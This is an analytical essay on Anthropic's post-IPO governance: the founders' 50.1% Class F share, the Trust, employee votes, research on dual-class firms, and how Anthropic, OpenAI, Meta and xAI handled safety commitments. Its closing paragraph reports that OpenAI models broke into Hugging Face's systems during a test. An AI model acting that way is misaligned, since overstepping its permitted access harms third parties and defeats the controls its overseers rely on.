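In October 2026, loops reviewed the certificate of incorporation Anthropic had adopted the month before and found no provision that would let other shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required large majorities of several classes and the Trust's consent. loops guessed that the override was in the trust agreement and urged Anthropic to publish it.

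Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic's founders, acting with the employees, can now overrule or abolish the Trust. In 2024, critics had mostly feared that investors would abolish it to make more money.

### One share with half the votes

The founders' part in overruling the Trust comes from a share that did not exist until the listing. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* described a plan to protect Anthropic's leaders from outside shareholders, and noted that they had never had extra votes. By September the company was asking its shareholders to approve the plan, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

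According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company would issue a single Class F share to Founder LLC immediately before the offering closed. The share has no economic rights, so it earns no dividends and no part of the proceeds if Anthropic is sold, but it always carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Members of the public can buy Class A shares, which have one vote each and together carry the other 49.9%. Business partners such as Amazon and Google mostly hold Class N stock, which has no votes unless the law requires them.

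Founder LLC has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority decides how to cast the vote, so four members are enough, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. Benjamin Mann, who is often called a co-founder and has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, is not a member.

The founders' 50.1% cannot be added to the Trust's four seats because they belong to separate votes (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). The Trust has no vote on general matters. The founders have no vote on the Trust's four directors, but Founder LLC decides the elections for the other three. Ya Libnan lists these three as Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and a third person whom the draft prospectus had not yet named.

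Before the listing, outside investors who held voting preferred stock elected that third director, Yasmin Razavi, according to loops. The listing moved the seat into the general vote, where the founders have the majority, so outside investors lost the only seat they controlled. They paid about $93.5 billion for Class A shares in the same listing.

### When founders disagree or leave

Zuckerberg and Musk each control their company's votes alone, but Anthropic's founders have to agree with one another. If most of them can't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

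Suppose one founder has left and the other six are split three to three over a proposal to publish more safety tests. If Class A holders vote 70% in favour, 70% of the Class F votes also count in favour, and the proposal passes. Critics who had persuaded half the founders would therefore need only a majority of the Class A votes. This rule is more likely to matter after a founder leaves, because seven founders can't tie on a yes-or-no question unless one abstains.

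A founder can lose membership of Founder LLC by quitting Anthropic, selling too many shares or being removed by the others for "cause", and membership also ends at death. The rule on quitting discourages founders from resigning in protest. All seven left OpenAI in 2020, but a founder who now left Anthropic over safety could lose a seventh of the controlling vote to the six who stayed.

The Class F share ends once the LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Until then it keeps its full 50.1%, even if only three members remain. Two of those three would be a majority, so they could one day decide the general vote at a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Ya Libnan's account refers to "co-founders or their successors", which suggests the share might outlast the original seven if successors can take their places.

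After the founder share ends, Class A holders will elect the three general directors, but not all in the same year. The board will split into three groups of similar size serving three-year terms, according to KSL. Companies once favoured this arrangement as a defence against hostile takeovers, because a buyer has to win elections in more than one year to replace most of the board. The Class T share does not expire, so the Trust would still choose four directors, and its trustees would have more power than they do now.

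### What happens when the founders give their shares away

Founders whose shares carry ten votes each lose control if their combined stake falls below one-eleventh of the company. Anthropic's founders were close to that threshold when the company listed, and they have promised to give away most of what they own.

Lichtenberg reports that each of Anthropic's seven founders holds about 240 million shares, or 1.68 billion in all. He also reports that the company put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the total, into its Public Benefit Fund. That implies a total of about 16.9 billion shares, of which the founders owned about 10%.

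The listing lowered the founders' stake to 9.2%. Anthropic issued about 1.1 billion new Class A shares and sold another 313 million Class N shares privately, according to overfeed.news' *Anthropic announces closing of initial public offering* (2026). That brings the total to about 18.4 billion shares. At the offering price of $83, the company would be worth $1.52 trillion, close to the $1.5 trillion it had expected, which suggests the estimated share count is about right. Dario Amodei's own stake comes to about 1.3%, less than the 2% Deccan Chronicle gave in August.

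The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, and Lichtenberg writes that each could give away 98% and still keep a say over the Class F share. The table compares that share with a hypothetical structure in which the founders' shares carry ten votes each until they are given away, and all other shares carry one.

| Founders give away | Their combined stake | Their votes with ten-vote shares | The Class F vote |
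|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.2% | about 50% | 50.1% |
| 80% | 1.8% | 16% | 50.1% |
| 98% | 0.2% | 2% | 50.1% |

With ten-vote shares, the founders would have had to choose between keeping their promise to charity and keeping control. The Class F share lets them do both. It also lets Anthropic, which needs a lot of capital, issue as much stock as it likes without threatening the founders' majority.

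The founders can also vote their Class A shares, which for now adds at least 4.6 percentage points and brings their total to almost 55%. A shareholder proposal that all seven opposed could get no more than about 45%, compared with 39% at Meta, and would fail at either company. At Anthropic, though, a founder who disagrees with the LLC's decision can still vote 240 million shares with the critics.

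The Public Benefit Fund doesn't give anyone outside Anthropic a vote either. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company wholly owns the fund, and its board may add another 2% of the shares each time Anthropic's value rises by half. OpenAI, by contrast, is controlled by a charity.

### The employees' votes

Founder LLC's 50.1% isn't enough to overrule the Trust without support from employees, who receive Class E stock. These shares, which the co-founders don't receive, have no economic rights and carry votes on only a few matters. Popular AI describes those matters as specified protections. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the employees' stock would act as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

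Some way of overruling the trustees is reasonable, because they choose their own successors and a Trust that had become foolish or corrupt could otherwise keep electing most of the board forever. Anthropic says in its prospectus, as quoted by KSL, that it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". If someone with no duty to the mission came to hold the Class T share, directors would still have to follow the rules on Anthropic's public benefit.

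Employees are in some ways a good choice for this role. They know far more about what happens inside Anthropic than index fund managers do, and many joined because they worry about AI. Anyone trying to abolish the Trust would have to make a public case that persuaded thousands of them, any of whom might talk to a journalist. Critics could also appeal to employees, who would have a formal vote.

But the staff may be too loyal to the founders to be much of a check on them. OpenAI's staff sided with Altman against their board in 2023. Anthropic's employees own stock whose price could fall if the Trust delayed a model, and they work for the people who would ask for their votes.

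If the Trust's four directors dismissed Amodei because they thought he was about to release a dangerous model, the founders would still control the Class F share. Even if Amodei lost his place in the LLC, the other six would keep theirs as long as they stayed at the company. They could ask employees to join them in overruling the Trust, install friendlier directors and bring him back. Anthropic's employees could threaten to leave, the only option OpenAI's staff had, and they could also vote.

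If trustees expect to lose a vote to override them, they may never dismiss anyone, and the override would then protect the founders without being used. The employees' vote protects the Trust only if many employees would side with the trustees against a popular chief executive.

### The case for insulating the founders

Anthropic calls its founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It justifies giving them so many votes by arguing that safety can be expensive and public shareholders may refuse to pay for it. Delaying a powerful model by six months could cost billions of dollars in sales and let a competitor take the customers. Founders who can't lose a shareholder vote can accept that cost and explain the decision later.

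Ya Libnan cites two examples of restraint from the draft prospectus. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and chose not to build image and video generators, although they could make money. The second decision was less of a sacrifice because the company says it wanted the computing power for research and safety. It has also kept Anthropic out of the kind of scandal that Grok's images caused. Anthropic made both decisions before the Class F share existed, so they show that its leaders will sometimes turn down revenue, but not that they needed a guaranteed majority to do so.

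The Trust already provided most of the protection this argument calls for. Without the Class F share, public investors would elect three of Anthropic's seven directors, so they couldn't take over the board even if a delayed model angered them. They also couldn't normally force a merger or rewrite the certificate of incorporation, because Delaware law usually requires the board to approve either one first.

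The new share adds protection for the founders themselves. It secures the Amodeis' own seats and lets the founders veto a merger or a change to the certificate that the Trust's directors support. It also lets the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Someone who believes in the Trust could therefore accept everything Anthropic says about short-sighted shareholders and still wonder why the founders needed half the votes.

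The best argument for the founder share is that the Trust might fail. The Trust was slow to fill its board seat in 2026, and the founders have thought about the dangers of AI for much longer than its current trustees. If the trustees started choosing directors who cared mainly about profit, committed founders with their own votes would be a useful second defence.

### The case against

The objection is that the founders themselves may go wrong. Investors can't outvote them, and Anthropic tells buyers of Class A shares that they generally can't affect the outcome of any vote "regardless of how they vote". The public has no vote, and the trustees have to worry about being overruled.

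The founders are still easier to remove from management than Musk, whom SpaceX's directors can't dismiss. Four of Anthropic's directors can vote to replace Amodei as chief executive, and the founders would need the employees' support to undo the Trust's control. How much this exposes Amodei to public criticism depends on whether the trustees would act against him and whether the employees would back the founders, neither of which has been tested.

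Giving away shares strengthens the arguments both for and against insulating Anthropic's founders from falls in the company's value. If a decision cut that value by $10 billion, the founders would now lose about $920 million between them. They would lose about $180 million after giving away 80% of their shares, and about $18 million after giving away 98%. A safety delay would then cost them very little, but so would a scandal or a serious error of judgement. They might still care about the share price on behalf of the charities that had received the shares.

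Ya Libnan cites Meta as a warning about founders who don't listen. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the subject at annual meetings. The example supports the argument less well than it seems to, because only 11% of Meta's independent votes in 2026 supported linking pay to child safety. The outcome might have been the same if Zuckerberg had done whatever most investors wanted. The activists' warning was useful, but they were a minority, and a leader can choose to listen to a minority under any share structure.

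### The dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, pressed Anthropic to let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. The designation threatened Anthropic's business with defence contractors as well as with the department.

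Neither the Trust nor any class of stock could have prevented the designation, because the department was acting as a customer and a public authority. A lawsuit did help Anthropic, and a company with one vote per share could have brought the same case. On 27 August a federal court in northern California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation, according to a timeline in *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

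Supporters of founder control could reply that the structure matters earlier, when a chief executive decides whether to fight. Shareholders who saw a large customer leaving might have told Amodei to give the Pentagon what it wanted. This is plausible, but Anthropic's leaders refused in early 2026 without any special votes, and their investors at the time don't seem to have punished them. In May the company raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Anthropic (2026).

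Public shareholders might be less patient than Anthropic's private investors, who chose a company that talked constantly about safety. Index funds will own it because it is large. If a similar dispute broke out now and the shares fell by a third, the Class F vote would keep the founders in their jobs, but it would not help employees whose savings had shrunk or contractors who were afraid of using Claude.

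The dispute also shows that a company's critics don't always want more caution, since an elected government's defence department was the critic here and wanted fewer restrictions. People who agree with Anthropic's two limits will be glad that its leaders could hold out. Those who think elected officials should decide how the military uses AI have more reason to be uneasy about seven founders with a permanent majority.

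### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned buyers that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests". Including the long term was unusually frank, because it meant that some decisions might never pay off. Founders with extra votes often promise that patience will pay off, as Meta's board does. Anthropic also warned investors about political backlash. As at SpaceX, such warnings help protect the company if investors complain later.

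Mowshowitz found the rest of the prospectus much less bold. He thought Anthropic was playing down the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would not adopt the rest of "Pacing the Frontier", a set of proposals for slower AI development, unless the whole industry did. He also reports that Anthropic's main business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

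If that reading is right, competition constrains Anthropic more than its shareholders do. The founders' voting majority protects them from shareholders who object to a delay, but it can't stop OpenAI or Google from releasing a model while Anthropic waits. Anthropic gives this as its reason for not slowing down alone.

The warnings did not deter buyers. On 17 November Anthropic planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. A day later it offered 980 million at $83, according to Anthropic (2026), and the underwriters then exercised their option to buy another 147 million. Trading began on 19 November. Most buyers probably wanted a share of a company whose quarterly revenue had just grown by 45%, and would have accepted almost any rules, though some may have admired the structure.

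Anthropic may need investors again. It had about $131 billion on hand when it filed, by Mowshowitz's count, and the listing and private sale brought in almost $118 billion more before expenses. It has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power. Customers will have to provide much of the difference, and investors may provide the rest. Investors can't vote the founders out, but they can decline to buy the next issue of shares.

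## What research on founder-controlled companies finds

Anthropic's founders say they need half the votes because public shareholders may refuse to pay for safety. Founders have defended extra votes in similar terms for decades, and researchers have compared hundreds of companies to find out what effect those votes have. They have mostly studied whether founder control makes investors richer, and much less often how such companies respond to public criticism.

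### Vision and its expiry date

In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, Goshen and Hamdani argue that founders want control so that they can carry out plans that outsiders can't yet judge. When a young company does badly, its investors can't easily tell whether the founder is incompetent, unlucky or just needs more time. They will want the right to dismiss a founder who may be incompetent, and a founder who believes in the plan will want to deny them that right.

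Goshen and Hamdani's main example is Henry Ford. The investors who controlled his first car company wanted to start selling, while he wanted to perfect the design, and they eventually shut the company down. Investors at his second company replaced him after the same argument. He kept control of the third, the Ford Motor Company. But the second company, renamed Cadillac, also succeeded without him, selling a car he had designed. Goshen and Hamdani acknowledge that the story shows why founders value control but doesn't show that founders are always right.

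Goshen and Hamdani's theory gives Anthropic less support than it first seems to. The vision they defend is a plan to earn unusually high returns, which all shareholders would receive in proportion to their stakes. Anthropic, however, has told investors that some of its decisions may conflict even with their long-term financial interests. Someone could accept the theory in full and still object to a safety measure that never pays for itself. Anthropic would have to justify such a measure by its benefit to people outside the company, which the theory does not cover.

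Bebchuk and Kastiel's criticism of SpaceX's rules drew on years of earlier work, in which they raise two main objections to permanent founder control. In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), they argue that its benefits fade over time while its drawbacks grow. For example, Sumner Redstone was a formidable businessman when the media company Viacom adopted two classes of shares in 1990, but by 2016 he was 93, and a lawsuit alleged that he could no longer walk, read or speak coherently. Public investors owned about 90% of Viacom's equity and had no say in who ran it.

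Under one proposal, founders' extra votes would expire after 10 or 15 years unless the other shareholders agreed to extend them. Facebook, now Meta, went public in 2012, so a ten-year limit would have put Zuckerberg's control to a vote in 2022. He might have lost, because Meta's market value fell that year and investors blamed its share structure, according to Kim, Levit and Michaely (2026), in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*.

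The second objection, in Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, is the one they later applied to Musk, that a founder with a small stake bears little of the cost of a mistake. Suppose a founder owns a fraction *a* of the company and is considering something that would bring a private benefit *B* but reduce the company's value by *L*. The founder's own share of the loss is *aL*, so the founder comes out ahead whenever

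*L* < *B* / *a*

If the private benefit is worth $100 million, a founder with 25% of the company gains from any action that costs it less than $400 million. With 5%, the limit rises to $2 billion. The benefit could even be the satisfaction of not giving in to critics. The same formula gives these limits for the founders of AI companies, treating Anthropic's seven as one person:

| Who has control | Stake | Largest company loss worth accepting for a $100 million private benefit |
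|---|---|---|
| Musk at SpaceX | 42% | $240 million |
| Zuckerberg at Meta | 13.5% | $740 million |
| Anthropic's founders now | 9.2% | $1.1 billion |
| Anthropic's founders after giving away 80% | 1.8% | $5.4 billion |

The calculation assumes founders care only about their own gains, which poorly describes people who plan to give away most of their shares.

In April 2016, Facebook's shareholders approved a plan that would have let Zuckerberg sell two-thirds of his shares and keep control with about 4% of the company. His own votes decided the outcome. Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017 when faced with a shareholder lawsuit, in which Bebchuk was an expert witness. This lawsuit, like the one later settled over Cambridge Analytica, limited Zuckerberg's power in a way that a shareholder vote could not.

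### Who lists with two classes of shares

Founder control used to be rare in new listings. Ritter (2026) counts one dual-class company among the 71 operating companies that listed in 1980 in *Initial Public Offerings*. Adams and Ferreira (2026) use his data in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* to show that the dual-class share of listings rose from roughly 10% in 2000 to about 35% in 2025. Kim and colleagues put the 2025 figure at over 40%, probably because they count a different set of companies. Dual-class companies made up about 95% of 2025 technology listings by value, so SpaceX and Anthropic followed industry custom when they gave founders extra votes.

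Founders may be getting more votes because they can bargain for them. A study by Aggarwal and three co-authors, which Adams and Ferreira describe, covers nearly 6,000 American listings from 1994 to 2019. Founders were more likely to keep control when private investors had plenty of money to spend, since a founder who doesn't need the stock market can set terms. But money may be plentiful just when investors are most excited about founders, so that excitement could also explain the link. In their summary, *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (2021), Aggarwal and the co-authors also report that founder control is more common at young companies with valuable patents. AI companies fit that description well, and private investors have plenty of money for them.

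### What happens to value

In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Gompers, Ishii and Metrick compiled the first comprehensive list of American dual-class companies, covering 1995 to 2002. They found that companies were worth more when insiders owned more of the stock and less when insiders held more of the votes.

Such a comparison can't easily show that the votes lowered the value, because founders may take more votes at companies that would have been worth less anyway. Gompers and colleagues tried to correct for this by using traits that predict two share classes, such as a company being named after a person. Adams and Ferreira doubt that this works, because a company named after its founder differs from others in many ways. In the corrected results, the effect of votes mostly disappeared, while the benefit of insiders owning more stock generally remained. This finding counts against Anthropic's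 combination of guaranteed votes and shrinking stakes, although most of the companies in the sample were nothing like Anthropic, and many were family businesses and media groups.

In *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2008), Masulis, Wang and Xie studied 503 companies in which insiders held on average 67% of the votes and 39% of the stock. At companies with a wider gap between insiders' votes and stock, chief executives were paid more and investors reacted worse to acquisitions. Extra cash held by these companies and their large capital spending were also worth less to outside shareholders.

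The last result is the most relevant to companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on computing. But the researchers measured the gap as the ratio of insiders' votes to their stock, so either more votes or less stock could explain the pattern. They also did not try to rule out that badly run companies choose wide gaps.

Later work suggests that whether dual-class companies are worth more than others depends on their age. *The Life Cycle of Dual-Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste, 2024) studied 695 dual-class companies that listed between 1980 and 2019, and matched 563 of them to similar companies with one class of shares. At the end of the year of listing, the dual-class companies were worth about 14% more relative to their assets than the matched companies. The premium lasted about six years and then became a discount. Only companies with founder-managers under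 49 had a premium at the start, and the later discount was concentrated in companies where the gap between insiders' share of the votes and their share of the stock had grown.

By this pattern, Meta is well past the age at which the benefit runs out, while SpaceX and Anthropic have only just listed. But investors may have paid a high price and let the founders keep control because they were keen on certain companies at the start, and that enthusiasm would also fade.

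Kim and colleagues deal with this problem better by following companies that changed their share structure. Their data include about 1,150 companies that had two classes of shares at some point between 1971 and 2022, of which about 230 switched to that structure and about 350 abandoned it. They compared each company's value before and after the change with the value of companies that did not switch over the same years. Value rose after a switch to two classes, but the gain disappeared within ten years. The number of patents also rose and stayed higher.

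Their explanation combines the two sides of the theoretical dispute. A founder who can't be dismissed works harder on the company, knowing that nobody can take it away once the work is done. But the founder also becomes more entrenched and uses more of the company's money for private ends. In their model, the fraction lost in this way after *t* years is

*φ*(1 − *e*^(−*τt*))

where *φ* is the most the founder will ever take and *τ* is how quickly the founder becomes entrenched. If *φ* is 10% and *τ* is 0.1, the founder takes about 4% of the company's cash flow after five years and nearly 9% after twenty.

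The companies chose when to switch, so something else may have changed at the same time, though switchers and non-switchers had followed similar trends beforehand. Patents are also a poor guide to what the public wants from an AI company. A founder who feels secure may invent more, and in AI some of those inventions could be what critics worry about.

Kim and colleagues also disagree with Bebchuk and Kastiel about expiry dates for founder control. A founder who knows that control will end in ten years has less reason to put in the early work, so a time limit could deprive investors of some of the benefit it is meant to preserve. This objection is weak for Meta because the early work there was finished long ago.

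### Whether extra votes keep leaders in their jobs

Adams and Ferreira tested whether supervoting shares protect chief executives by comparing tenures at 3,290 American companies that listed between 2000 and 2025. Over the ten years after listing, the first chief executive could expect to serve 6.2 years at a dual-class company and 6.5 years at a single-class one, a difference that could easily be chance. Among founders, the gap was about seven weeks. Founders lasted 1.1 years longer than other chief executives, whatever the share structure.

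Aran, Broughman and Pollman (2025) matched 79 venture-backed dual-class companies to similar companies with one class of shares. Chief executives resigned or were replaced at almost the same rate in both groups, about 7% a year, and poor performance was about equally likely to be the reason. The main difference was that single-class companies were acquired twice as often.

These results are a reason not to assume that anyone with extra votes is safe, but they are weak evidence about Musk or Zuckerberg. In an earlier study by Field and Lowry, the chief executive held less than a tenth of the votes at nearly 60% of newly listed dual-class companies. In about 22% of the dual-class listings they studied, a parent company held the shares with extra votes, so those votes did not protect the chief executive's job. Founders who stay very long are too few to affect an average. Adams and Ferreira found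 only 13 founders of dual-class companies still running them 13 years after listing. None of these studies covers a rule like SpaceX's, under which only Musk's own class of shares can remove him.

A leader who holds no extra votes can also be hard to dismiss. *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law* (2023) argues that boards defer to chief executives they consider irreplaceable, even when those executives have no formal control over the directors. This fits Altman's case in 2023 better than any theory about share classes.

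### Newspapers, boycotts and pollution

Researchers know much less about how founder-controlled companies treat the public. Adams and Ferreira note that few papers on dual-class companies examine anything other than the companies' value. The studies they review that do so cover matters such as pay, debt and financial reporting, and none compares companies' records on pollution or social controversies. Adams and Ferreira leave open whether giving power to founders with a vision will help to solve problems such as global warming or make them worse. The closest evidence comes from studies of public pressure that did not focus on share classes.

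One exception comes from Belgium, where the Brussels stock exchange tried in the 1930s to shame dual-class companies by printing asterisks beside their names, one for companies founded with dual-class shares and two for those that switched later. Adams and Ferreira report that Moortgat, de Jong and Deloof (2025) found that share prices barely moved for the first group and fell sharply for the second. Investors evidently cared about the label when they already had reason to distrust the company. The study can't separate the effect of the asterisks very well from that of other news that affected all the companies at once, and it measures how investors reacted, not whether any controlling owner gave in to the pressure.

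In *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media* (2008), Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales studied cases from 1999 to 2002 in which Russian companies had mistreated their minority shareholders. These shareholders often faced a controlling owner and could expect little help from the courts. Hermitage, an investment fund, took many of the cases to foreign journalists. Companies were more likely to reverse an abuse when British and American newspapers covered it.

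To check whether newspapers had picked the abuses that were easiest to reverse, the researchers used the list of companies that Hermitage already owned at the start of the period. The fund had more reason to publicise abuses at those companies, whether or not they were likely to back down, and the effect of coverage remained. The result could still be misleading if Hermitage had bought shares in companies that were unusually sensitive to foreign opinion.

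Press coverage worked partly by damaging the companies' reputations abroad and partly by pushing Russian regulators to act. Coverage can affect AI companies in both ways. The Grok scandal clearly shows regulatory pressure, as xAI made its main change after several governments had stepped in. Reputational pressure may be weaker for AI companies. The Russian coverage was about the mistreatment of investors, so an oil company that wanted foreign capital had to reassure foreign investors about that same abuse. People who bought SpaceX shares had much less at stake in how Grok treated strangers.

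Brayden King's *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008) examined American boycotts between 1990 and 2005. Companies conceded more often when a boycott received a lot of press attention, and they were more vulnerable if their reputation or sales had already been falling. King found the boycotts through newspapers, so the sample omits those that failed without press coverage. The result probably applies to chatbots that people can easily replace, but it applies less well to a company whose sales are growing as fast as Anthropic's, or to Grok, whose losses Starlink can cover.

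Some owners may care about criticism for reasons unrelated to sales. *Socioemotional Wealth and Corporate Responses to Institutional Pressures* (Berrone, Cruz, Gomez-Mejia and Larraza-Kintana, 2010) compared the toxic emissions of 194 American companies from 1998 to 2002. Family-controlled companies polluted less than the others, especially when their operations were concentrated in one area. The pattern held whether or not a family member was chief executive. The researchers think that families value their standing among neighbours and don't want to be known as polluters.

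This finding is the best reason to doubt that a controlling owner must be indifferent to the public. Founders who have spent their adult lives on a company may take an attack on it personally, while an index fund manager wouldn't. But the study covers industries that have to report their emissions, and families may differ from other owners in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

How an owner responds to criticism also depends on whose opinion the owner values. A family that owns a paper mill has to live among the people whose water it could pollute, while the people harmed by an AI model could be anywhere. An AI founder's neighbours probably work in technology too, and some may admire a founder for ignoring the press. Musk is as closely identified with his companies as any family is with its own, yet Grok kept its "Spicy" mode despite criticism.

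### Companies that foundations own

Nonprofit foundations have long controlled some of Denmark's largest companies, including the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. These companies are the nearest precedent for OpenAI. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned Danish companies borrowed less, survived longer and replaced their managers less often than other companies. These companies may have been unusually solid to begin with, since founders tend to leave foundations businesses that have already succeeded. OpenAI, by contrast, is still losing money and needs far more capital than a brewer like Carlsberg.

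Hansmann and Thomsen's *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013) is more directly relevant to OpenAI. It examines 113 foundation-owned Danish companies from 2003 to 2008 and measures how separate each foundation kept its board and affairs from the company's. Companies with greater separation did better financially. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that a foundation board at some distance from the company judges its managers more objectively, as an outside owner would. Success might also make it easier for a company and its foundation to stay separate, so the separation may not have caused the better results.

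Nine of the OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, which is nearly the opposite of the separation that went with the highest profits in Denmark. Nobody has shown that separate boards also make a company safer or quicker to answer critics. But the reasoning should apply at least as well to safety, because directors find it hard to be objective about a release they have already approved as members of the company's board.

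Foundations can act forcefully when they want to. In October 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that its chairman and six other independent directors would leave after a disagreement with the foundation that controls it. The foundation owned little more than a quarter of the shares, about the same proportion as OpenAI's foundation held in OpenAI at the time, but had most of the votes. It wanted faster changes because the company was losing ground to a competitor in weight-loss drugs, not because the public had complained.

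## How the four companies answered the same safety criticism

Meta could delete a few lines of its chatbot rules much more easily than xAI could restrict Grok's image tools, so the speed of their responses is weak evidence about the effect of ownership. A fairer comparison uses three demands that all four companies faced: to publish a safety framework, a safety report with each major model, and a policy that protects staff who report dangers.

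### Three demands, four answers

The first demand was that the companies keep a promise they had made. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including all four, signed voluntary commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits each company to publishing a safety framework on severe risks, which lists the dangerous abilities the company will test for and what it will do if a model has them. The companies had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their frameworks.

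The second demand goes back to a White House meeting in July 2023, when several companies promised to report on any major new model more powerful than those already available. Fortune (2025) notes that xAI did not publicly join them, but in Seoul it promised to disclose what its models could do and what they should not be used for.

In June 2024, a group made up mostly of current and former OpenAI employees called on AI companies to let workers warn the public about dangers.

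| Demand | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (promised May 2024, due February 2025) | September 2023, before the promise | December 2023, before the promise | February 2025, on time | Draft in February 2025, final version in August, six months late |
| Safety report with each major model (July 2023 and May 2024) | Normally at launch | Normally at launch, but none for GPT-4.1 in April 2025 | Report on Muse Spark by June 2026 | Grok 4's report came six weeks after launch |
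| Public policy protecting staff who report dangers (June 2024) | By February 2026, up to 20 months later | October 2024, four months later | No full policy by June 2026 | No policy by June 2026 |

xAI was the slowest on the first two demands. It released a draft framework in February 2025 and gave itself until 10 May to finish it, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. The Midas Project pointed out that xAI had missed the date. On 9 July xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report. It published a finished framework and a report on Grok 4 on 20 August.

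Critics had complained about both delays, so they may deserve some of the credit. But the European Union's rules for makers of general-purpose AI models had taken effect at the start of that month, and xAI had signed the safety chapter of the code that helps companies comply with them. The new rules could explain the timing at least as well as the criticism does.

Meta met the Paris deadline about a week early. The Midas Project still counted it, along with xAI, among the majority of signatories that had not fully kept the promise, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025).

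Anthropic and OpenAI look best on the first demand, but they had published their frameworks before companies signed the Seoul commitments. Their early publication is therefore evidence of what their leaders already wanted to do, rather than of how they react to pressure. OpenAI also released GPT-4.1 without a report, saying the model was not at the frontier. xAI's release of Grok 4 without one is worse, because xAI was presenting that model as its most powerful.

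The third demand is a better test of whether pressure worked. OpenAI answered first, perhaps because its own employees had led the campaign. Anthropic dropped non-disparagement clauses from its severance agreements in July 2024, a month after the letter, but took much longer to publish a full policy. Meta has a whistleblower policy that only the people it covers can read. xAI has told outsiders about its protections but has not published them.

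### The AI Safety Index

The best-known attempt to grade AI companies by a common standard is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. When the institute published the first edition in 2024, its president, Max Tegmark, said the purpose was "not to shame anybody", according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. In its summary of the July 2026 edition, the institute gives the aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards", which seems to conflict with Tegmark's earlier statement.

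For the July edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to governance. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, on an absolute scale from A+ (4.3 points) to F (zero), and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the areas.

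| Company | Overall grade, July 2026 | Score | Overall grade, December 2025 | Governance grade, July 2026 | Quality of whistleblowing policy, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | 5.4 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D | D+ | 4.7 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F | 1.0 |

Of the other five companies, Google DeepMind got a C, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

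Meta and xAI did worse than Anthropic and OpenAI, as expected if founder control makes a company indifferent to criticism. Google DeepMind fits this explanation less well. It finished much closer to OpenAI than to Meta, although the founders of its parent company, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, also hold supervoting shares.

The governance grades can't test this theory fairly, because a company's structure is one of the four governance indicators. Reviewers gave Anthropic credit for having a trust, so its B grade doesn't show that the Trust changed anything the company did. The reviewers' notes on structure described Meta and Google DeepMind only as for-profit companies, without mentioning their founders' votes. Anthropic's grade is also older than the Class F share that now gives its founders a majority.

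### Why a good document is weak evidence

Most of the Index's evidence comes from what companies publish about themselves. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true. A company with a good written policy but poor practices can therefore outscore one whose good practices are undocumented.

In July 2026 the Index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad range of tests and work with outside testers. The same month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, after staff had missed several warnings. The reviewers had already noticed that OpenAI finished outside testing only after employees had been using a model widely, so problems inside the company could go unexamined.

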